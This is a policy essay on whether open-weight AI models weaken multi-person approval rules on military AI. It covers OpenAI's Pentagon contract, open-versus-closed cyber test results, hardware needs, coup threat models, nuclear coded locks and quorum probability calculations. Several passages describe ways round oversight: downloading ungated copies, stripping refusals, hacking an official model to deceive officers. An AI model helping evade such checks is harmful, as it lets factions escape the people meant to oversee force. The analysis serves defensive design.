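The surveillance terms are firmer, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon amended them on 2 March after a public backlash. They now prohibit deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. But they are still contract terms, and few outsiders could discover a breach on a classified network.

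OpenAI's cleared staff might notice misuse while they help the government use the models and help improve the safeguards. If they did, OpenAI could end the contract and presumably stop the service, which Anthropic had no technical means of doing. OpenAI describes these staff as "in the loop", a phrase that usually suggests a person who must approve something, but none of the published clauses gives them that power.

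### The draft that asked for fewer refusals

A contract excerpt published in September 2026 seemed to undercut OpenAI's account. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit and published part of it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The contract expanded a 2025 deal worth up to $200 million and required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

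An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government gave conflicting answers about whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after several days said it was not final. Both parties had also signed a separate paper on 6 February that indicates OpenAI accepted the contents of a version with the same number. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same Mission Models heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. Releasing that section would probably settle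 the matter.

The denials may well be true, since government offices do release the wrong file. But even by OpenAI's explanation, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. In March, Mulligan wrote that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". That is hard to reconcile with a proposed contract that called for minimal refusals, unless she meant only the final round of talks.

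EdgeRunner AI removed refusals from its laptop model because they can block military work, and the Pentagon likely wants closed models that rarely refuse for the same reason. Consumer ChatGPT, for example, declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Even if a closed model refuses almost nothing, its host can still block requests, whereas the user of a laptop copy without refusals may be able to remove any remaining safeguards.

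### How many people have to approve

No contract clause OpenAI has published requires more than one person to approve a command. The contract mentions decisions that need approval by "a human decisionmaker", in the singular, and only where existing law or policy requires it. Public accounts of GenAI.mil describe no multi-person rule. Classified procedures may be stricter, but on the public evidence, the multi-person approval that open-weight models are supposed to weaken is mostly a proposal from researchers such as those at Forethought.

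The nearest existing rule for AI weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Under the 2023 version, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

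This resembles a 3-of-3 quorum, but the officials approve a type of weapon, not each use of it. Once they have approved a drone, the directive does not require three signatures before a commander launches one. A chatbot that drafts a strike plan for an officer to read probably needs no such review, since it is not a weapon. The boundary is disputed, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

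The best-known American gate on individual commands is the two-person rule for launching land-based nuclear missiles, which is much older than these models. Two officers in a launch centre have to turn their keys together. The president alone can order the launch, so the rule guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. The gate is on the weapon itself, so it works whichever AI model an officer uses for planning.

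Whether the Pentagon would accept something similar for AI is uncertain. One of Michael's complaints was that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, commanders have good reason not to want to ask a software company for permission during a battle. A rule that required three serving officers to sign would avoid Michael's complaint by keeping the decision inside the chain of command, but the appeals court's worry about systems that stop working mid-operation would still apply.

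## How close the open models of 2026 come to the frontier

The argument against quorum rules depends on the Capability premise, that open-weight models are good enough for the tasks that require a quorum. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

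Most of the careful testing concerns cyber operations, where a model's success is easy to check. Military planning has no comparable series of tests, so the cyber results are only a rough guide to it.

### Tests on a practice network

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded beginner, while the hardest eight require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

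AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI used these results to estimate that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten in 2025. V4-Pro doesn't fit the newer range very well, because on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Losing track of a long plan would also matter in military uses other than hacking.

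The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help with steps the model sometimes completes but not with steps it can't do.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

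If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while on a real network a string of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

A separate test on 41 software flaws showed a wider gap. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which the leading US models reached on about half of the flaws. The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the gap between what people can do with K3 and with a closed model is smaller than these scores suggest.

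### GLM-5.2 on a private test

In a broader study two weeks earlier, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Z.ai had claimed more, placing the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

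The scores below, in percent, suggest how honest testing could lead to both judgments. Three of the four tests are public. The fourth, PortBench, is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and CAISI checks the result with hidden tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
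| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Private tests tend to show wider gaps because public test questions circulate online, often with answers, and end up in training data. Developers can also tune their models for a well-known test, or choose which version to release by how well it scores. A company trying to prove it has caught up has more reason to do this than the company in front.

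Contamination may not explain the whole difference. Many public tests are old and have become so easy that every good model scores near 100%, so the scores no longer show which is better. PortBench may be hard enough that the best models still score differently.

Private testing can also exaggerate a gap. Evaluators who keep their questions secret will hesitate to send them to the developer's servers, and may instead run the model on other machines with the wrong settings, which can lower its score. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers at 8 bits per weight. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, which is good evidence that neither the setup nor the quantization hurt the model's performance much.

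The private score is probably the better guide for an army, because most of its maps, message formats and old software have never been on the internet.

### From three months to seven

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, slightly above the 150.0 of the eight-month-old GPT-5. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The scores have wide margins of error, and the range for K2.6 is about 148 to 159.

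Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025. The gap was longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

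Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 looked much better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym measures one skill, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Epoch's index combines several tests, so a model that excels at one kind of task but is weaker at others will rank lower on it.

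Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the general gap between open models and the frontier. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No earlier model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high relative to the frontier.

The lag in months depends on which dates are compared. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grew to 93 days by 3 December because Raschka was counting back from a later date, although neither model had changed. Counting back from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro through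 its own service, gives 52 days. The leading closed model had meanwhile reached 368 points, against 337 for K3.1 Pro.

The newest cyber test shows a longer gap. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new practice networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so K3.1 Pro was four or five months behind. Neither model finished the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available cyber ability has risen. In July, AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring, but by November one open model had done so.

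American open models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that until mid-October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Muse Spark Open, from Meta, and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection, then roughly halved the gap between the leading American and Chinese open models. Amazon released the weights of a stronger model, Ergo, on 1 December. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier at release, and about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

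A Pentagon contractor that avoids Chinese software would have to accept those extra three months. An officer acting without permission could simply download Kimi.

### When an older model is good enough

The capability gap matters little for work of fixed difficulty, such as translating a maintenance manual, because an open model only has to be good enough for the job.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models on software tasks. The estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that times how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling (4.4 / 5.5), so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours,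 which would put the equivalent open model at about 7 hours.

A two-hour job is well within both models' range, so the choice between them hardly matters, but it could decide whether a ten-hour job gets done. A commander would want a success rate far above half, though, which would limit both models to much shorter jobs.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to an era, because its designers choose tasks that are difficult for models of the time. They also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. The frontier has moved past those tasks, but they are still useful.

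Contests are different because the other side can also use AI. AISI describes the capability gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them. If defenders make these fixes, K3.1 Pro will find fewer weaknesses in their network than Mythos 5 would have found in June. Otherwise, the network remains as easy to attack as before, and an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit it.

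Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders may therefore have very little time to get a fix to users once it is published.

A weaker model can also be more useful than the best one if the best one refuses the task. Hugging Face wanted to investigate a breach it had suffered involving OpenAI's models. Guardrails on the leading US models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so the company used GLM-5.2, a weaker model that did not refuse.

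These estimates all date a closed model from its public release, but its developer had it earlier and may have had a better one by the release date. AISI notes that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a published gap of four months means that users of open models are seven months behind that company.

Chinese developers also hold models back, but people who want an ungated copy can use only the models that are released. A government may get early access to closed models, so its lead over people using downloaded models could be longer than any of the published figures. The government would have to be using the better model, though, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that politics can hinder that.

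### How much hardware the models need

The memory needed to hold a model is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of these 80-gigabyte chips. In practice it needs more, because the chips must also hold the text the model is working on.

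GLM-5.3 is much smaller. It uses the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The table compares the two with Amazon's Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion weights, and with a 20-billion-weight model like the one EdgeRunner AI put on a laptop.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | 80 GB accelerators at 8 bits |
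|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion-weight model | 10 GB | 1 | 20 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 350 GB | 5 | 700 GB | 9 |
| Amazon Ergo | 550 GB | 7 | 1,100 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 | 2,800 GB | 35 |

K3 needs 140 times as much memory as the laptop model, but only about five times as much arithmetic. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the others still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

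A battalion can easily run the 20-billion-weight model on its laptops, but that model is far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best closed models within a year. A unit that relies on laptops may therefore be up to a year behind, rather than three or four months. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators could run GLM-5.3 at 4 bits with 290 gigabytes to spare. The smaller computing clusters planned for US battalions in the Pacific might be able to do this, depending on their hardware.

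Where accelerators are scarce, desktop computers could run K3 instead, but slowly. Three machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each, like the two on which Meta has run Muse Spark Open, could just about hold K3 at 4 bits. K3 has to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for every token it writes. If each desktop reads 800 gigabytes a second and the machines take turns, K3 can write at most about 15 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, so one officer could use it for questions and drafts. At the same speed, the 100 million tokens in AISI's network test would take 77 days. Much of that total is input, which the model processes faster than it writes, but three desktops would still be much slower than a data centre.

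A defence contractor could run K3 on three servers with eight accelerators each. Ordinary fine-tuning would take about 560 accelerators, because the computer has to store the weights, the corrections and a record of earlier corrections. Together these use about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 45 terabytes for K3. LoRA, which trains only a small correction, needs little more memory than running the model, so a contractor would probably use it to adapt K3.

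A ministry with its own data centre could run any of these models for thousands of staff, or run many copies at once. But armies don't always have the chips they want. The sixteen accelerators that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would have enough memory for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, but slightly too little for K3 at 4 bits.

People without suitable hardware can rent it, and AISI's figures suggest the rent would be affordable. But the hosting company would then have some control over their copy of the model.

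### What developers and governments do before release

A developer can control a set of weights only before publishing them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber ability. It used the time for further tests and safety work, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were released.

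Two weeks is enough time to warn the maintainers of important software about a serious flaw, but very little time for an army or a hospital to install the fix on all of its machines.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training data before releasing the weights. AISI still found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's practice networks. The model might have been more dangerous if the data had been left in, but attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot was selling K3.1 Pro as an excellent programmer. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model on their own hacking data.

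The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly does not cover open-source models so far. An American company can therefore volunteer a closed model, which it could later restrict, but the framework leaves out open models, which no one can recall. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban.

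A US ban would have had a limited effect anyway, because the strongest open models come from China. The US government can still test those models, but a former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls its testing slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 much sooner, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders some warning.

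## What a military faction could and could not do with an ungated copy

Open-weight models can now do much of a staff officer's paperwork, and anyone can copy them. Whether that defeats a quorum rule depends mostly on what a faction could connect its copy to. Armed forces in the United States and China have run models under very different arrangements:

| Model | Who ran it | Who gave permission | Hardware | Gates that remained |
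|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT (from Llama) | Researchers at PLA institutes and universities | Their employers, but not Meta | Unpublished | None known on the model, which had no known link to secret data or weapons |
| DeepSeek | PLA units and laboratories | PLA buyers | Local servers, some without internet access | Whatever each unit's administrators imposed |
| Defense Llama | US combatant commands | Meta and the Pentagon | Scale AI's platform on classified networks | Credentials and the platform's administrators |
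| EdgeRunner 20B (from gpt-oss) | US service members, in trials | OpenAI's open licence, and the Navy for its own programs | Laptops | The laptop's login and any logs that someone collects |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Pentagon staff | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Government cloud | Login, limits on data and built-in safety controls |
| OpenAI's classified service | Pentagon users outside the intelligence agencies | OpenAI, by contract | Cloud only | OpenAI's filters, model training and cleared staff |

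The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil after months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that anything staff type into it stays inside the government's environment. The classified service has the most gates because OpenAI runs the filters itself.

No faction in these cases used a model against its own command. This is only weak evidence that a faction would not do so, because conspirators would try to hide it, and the open models of 2024 would have been much less useful to them than those of 2026. A better way to judge the Connection premise is to look at what different tasks require.

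### Work that needs little besides the model

A faction could use an ungated copy to draft orders, timetables, legal arguments and public statements, and to analyse information its members already have. FitzGerald and colleagues describe software that lets a soldier select a document, ask questions about it and follow links to the passages behind each answer. The software runs on anything from a local server to a mobile phone. An officer's own files can contain a lot of useful information, and a quorum rule on an official AI service would not stop the officer from feeding them to a private model.

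A model can also help a faction plan by suggesting a sequence of steps and checking it for problems. But it still needs recent information, some of which will be on a network the faction can't reach.

Gates on data may also fail, because models already contain some of the information the gates protect. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that developers train commercial models on personal information, some of it scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. They worry that armies could use this information for surveillance and targeting, and they propose keeping personal data out of the training data and separating military AI from commercial models. They also consider withholding weights futile, since attackers can use a closed model's answers alone to extract its training data or train an imitation of it.

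The point about imitation is sound, though an imitation is usually weaker than the original. Leaked personal data seems less useful to a faction, because whatever a model has memorised is at least as old as its training, and models often confuse facts about little-known people. A faction cannot learn from a model's weights where a minister is this afternoon, so a gate on live information still protects what matters most in a fast-moving crisis.

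It is also doubtful that paperwork usually holds plotters back. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most want to be on the winning side. Plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they traditionally seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable, and more people go along with it.

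A model could write a coup announcement in seconds, but plotters have never had much trouble writing one themselves. They lack a transmitter and enough officers who will stay silent during the broadcast.

### Work that still needs access

Other tasks depend on things that the model's weights don't contain.

| What the task needs | What stands in the way | How a faction might have it anyway |
|---|---|---|
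| Classified data | Networks that check identity and clearance | A member has lawful access |
| Authenticated orders | Recipients who check a code or signature | A member holds the key, or recipients don't check |
| Privileged accounts | Administrators who grant and revoke them | A member is an administrator |
| Weapons | Guards, crews and sometimes coded locks | Members already control them |
| Large computing clusters | Operators who assign the machines | A member runs the data centre |

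A more capable model does not always make it easier to forge orders. Orders can carry a digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without that key, a model could not sign an order even if it imitated a general's writing style perfectly. This protection disappears if units accept orders by ordinary email or phone, since AI can imitate text and voices.

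Computing clusters matter because a single copy of a model can do only as much work as a small staff. Many of Forethought's scenarios involve someone who controls millions of copies of a superhuman system, running day and night. A faction with one server could run far fewer copies, and a faction that tried to take over a data centre would need the centre's operators to cooperate or fail to notice.

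In every row of the table, the simplest way around the gate is a person who already has access. A faction that includes a network administrator and the commander of an armoured brigade is dangerous with or without a language model. The model would give three clever analysts an excellent planning tool, but they would have almost no forces to command.

### A lock that no model opens

The permissive action link is a gate on an effector, in this case a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon until someone enters a prescribed code. The people who guard the weapon therefore don't need the code. Similarly, crews of nuclear missiles and bombers must receive a code from outside after the president authorizes a strike.

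A copied model would not help a faction unlock a nuclear weapon, because the code is an arbitrary number that is not in the model's weights. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* that the newest locks take 6- or 12-digit codes and disable the warhead after too many wrong attempts. If a weapon with a 12-digit code allowed ten attempts, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of unlocking it, and a better model wouldn't improve those odds. Some weapons also have a system that destroys critical parts when it detects tampering.

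The US government installed these locks partly because it worried about its own soldiers. In a 1962 memo, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". Bellovin (2004), in a talk on the locks, lists rogue or pressured US troops among the threats, along with terrorists and enemy countries. The original motive was to stop allies from using US weapons stationed on their soil.

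In July 2016, a military faction in one of those allies, Turkey, tried to seize power while the United States was reportedly storing about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in the south of the country. According to Turkish officials cited in DW's *Turkey's Incirlik air base 'sealed off'* (2016), the plotters used jets to attack key buildings, including the parliament in Ankara. Turkey arrested Incirlik's Turkish commander, and officials said that personnel from the base had refuelled the plotters' F-16s in the air. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) notes that evidence of their involvement was scarce.

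The jets worked for whoever was in the cockpit, but the bombs reportedly had permissive action links that would have stopped someone who reached the vault from using them. None of these accounts describes an attempt to take the bombs, so the coup didn't really test the locks. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, describes other obstacles. The bombs were in underground vaults inside a perimeter that American forces guarded, and Turkey had no aircraft able to deliver them.

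Woolf also explains that these controls only have to delay intruders until security forces regain control. Some observers thought that a determined group with inside help might eventually disable the locks, but it would have to do so while American and NATO troops were trying to recover the bomb by force. The official definition in the Department of Energy's *Use Control* likewise covers "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. A coded lock on a drone would be much less effective if the plotters controlled the whole region and could work on the lock undisturbed for a month.

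Even a country can have trouble using weapons it does not control. When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had more than 1,700 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. It never had operational control of them, according to NTI's *Ukraine*, and they all went to Russia under a 1994 agreement. Ukraine's engineers might have found a way around the controls given years, but a faction in the middle of a coup may have only hours.

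The permissive action link separates having a weapon from having permission to use it. It is not itself a quorum rule, but a quorum rule can use the same kind of lock by dividing the code among several people. Some early versions of the link divided the code between two people.

A lock also has to suit the people who use it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it was worried that codes would not arrive in time. He said launch checklists included this combination until 1977. If he was right, for years the lock would not have stopped anyone who had read the checklist. The Air Force says it never used such a code to enable a missile.

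### Fewer accomplices, weaker locks

All this may understate the danger, because an ungated copy could reduce the number of people a faction needs. Each person left out is one fewer who might refuse or report the plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI does the work of 40 staff officers, only 60 people need to keep the secret, and the chance rises to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but a plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret, and a quorum rule on the official model would not change that.

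However, many coups have needed very few people. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A group of ten has no staff officers for AI to replace. AI would probably replace more people in a large state, where plotters have to coordinate many units and keep a complicated government running afterwards. Mature democracies may have the most to lose if coups need fewer people, because soldiers there rarely go along with one.

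Most weapons are also less well protected than nuclear bombs. Anyone holding a rifle can fire it, and whoever has the controller for a cheap commercial drone can generally fly it. Networks can be just as open. Every user of the 2025 prototype of the US Army's battlefield platform could see all the data, so a copied model connected through an ordinary account could have seen it too.

Software locks can also have flaws, and an ungated model with hacking skills could help a faction most by exploiting them. Forethought notes that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattacks despite their security measures. It worries that future autonomous weapons will share much of the same software, so one flaw could give an attacker control of many weapons at once. It doesn't think a faction could stage a coup by hacking today, because too few weapons are autonomous and a hacker would still need the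 cooperation of the crews who operate the rest.

The Connection premise therefore holds for paperwork but not for a well-guarded nuclear weapon. Whether it holds for ordinary weapons and networks depends on how strong their access controls are and, even more, on who has joined the faction.

### What a fourth signature is worth

A small calculation shows how this affects the design of a quorum rule. All the numbers are invented, and they describe a single attempt by a faction to misuse an official system. Five people hold keys to the system, and each would collude with probability 0.1, whatever the others do. A 3-of-5 rule fails if three, four or five of them collude:

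10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four colluders, respectively, from five people. Under a 4-of-5 rule, three colluders are no longer enough, so the first term disappears. This change alone lowers the probability by a factor of almost 19, to about 0.0005.

Now give the faction an ungated copy. Let *q* be the probability that the quorum fails and *c* the probability that the copy would be enough for the faction's purposes without the official system. If these are independent, the faction fails only when both routes fail, so:

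total risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)

| | 3-of-5 rule | 4-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| No ungated copy | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Copy suffices with probability 0.05 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Copy suffices with probability 0.001 | 0.96% | 0.15% |

If the probability *c* that the copy is enough is 0.05, requiring a fourth signature hardly reduces the risk, because even a perfect quorum would leave a risk of 5%. If the state also puts locks on the weapons, data and accounts that the faction would need, and this lowers *c* to 0.001, the risk under the 3-of-5 rule falls from 5.8% to about 1%. A fourth signature then cuts it by a further factor of more than six.

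Extra signatures also make it harder to use the system lawfully. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being out of contact when an urgent and lawful order needs approval. A 3-of-5 rule blocks the order if at least three are missing, which happens 0.9% of the time. A 4-of-5 rule blocks it if at least two are missing, which happens 8.1% of the time. A commander could reasonably object to the 4-of-5 rule if it lowers the risk of misuse only from 5.8% to 5.0%.

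### Conspirators don't decide independently

The calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently. In a real conspiracy, their decisions are closely connected because plotters approach people they trust, who are often friends or owe their careers to the same general. A lost war or a disputed election would also affect all five keyholders at once.

Singh's account adds another reason, because if people want to be on the winning side, each keyholder's decision depends on what they think the others will do. Davidson describes a tactic from the book in which plotters gather the top commanders and announce that everyone present has already agreed. Only some have, but nobody objects, and the silence convinces the waverers. A keyholder who sees two signatures on an order that needs three could feel similar pressure.

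Correlated collusion can make failure much more likely even if keyholders are no less loyal on average. Suppose that each keyholder colludes with probability 0.55 during a crisis and 0.05 otherwise, and that one attempt in ten comes during a crisis. The average probability is still 0.1, but the 3-of-5 rule now fails 6.0% of the time instead of 0.9%, and the 4-of-5 rule fails 2.6% of the time instead of 0.05%. Most of the stricter rule's apparent safety came from assuming that keyholders act independently.

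This also makes the fourth signature more useful when the faction has a copy. With *c* at 0.05, adding it lowers the total risk from 10.7% to 7.4%, because the quorum is now a serious weakness in its own right. If all five keyholders obey the same general, requiring five signatures gives no more protection than requiring one.

It would help to choose keyholders who answer to different people, such as a military officer, a civilian official and a judge. They also need a private line that their commander does not control, because keyholders who can check with one another would be harder to fool. Davidson explains that a minority can take over an army whose majority opposes it, because its opponents don't know how many others agree with them and are afraid to ask.

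The same crisis could also affect *c*. If it leads keyholders to side with the faction, the guards and technicians who protect the weapons may do so too.

### Where to put the signatures

Open weights most weaken quorum rules that control only what a general-purpose model writes. If three officers must sign before the official service will draft a plan, one officer can get a similar draft from a downloaded model. The rule may still be worth having. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power would act only if an easy chance came along. Someone who must first set up a secret copy has to make a deliberate decision and may leave evidence. But a state should not rely on such a rule to stop people who have already decided to seize power.

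Copies hardly weaken one kind of quorum rule on the model itself, the requirement that several people approve any change to the official model's weights or instructions. This requirement protects everyone who depends on the official model. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for advice, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has the army's support. This could create the shared expectation Singh describes. Plotters could not do it with their own copy, because nobody else is reading its answers.

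Rules on data and accounts work fairly well if they cover the right actions. Requiring three signatures to export a whole database or create a new administrator would be much less disruptive than requiring them for every database search, which would bring a headquarters to a halt. Live feeds are easier to protect than files because keyholders can cut off a feed but cannot retrieve a file that someone has already copied. Requiring signatures for unusually large jobs would also work for computing clusters.

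Ungated copies weaken a quorum rule least when the check runs in the weapon or in the equipment that passes orders to it. The check should run there because someone can avoid a check in the planning software by using different software. The rule must also cover changes to the keys and to the code that enforces it.

No army could put a coded lock on every weapon. A ship's missile defences may have only seconds to respond, and locking every rifle would be impractical. The case for locks is strongest for systems that let a few people control a lot of force, such as large groups of drones, long-range missiles and the accounts that update software across a whole fleet. Where speed matters, keyholders could unlock the weapons in advance for a particular mission and area.

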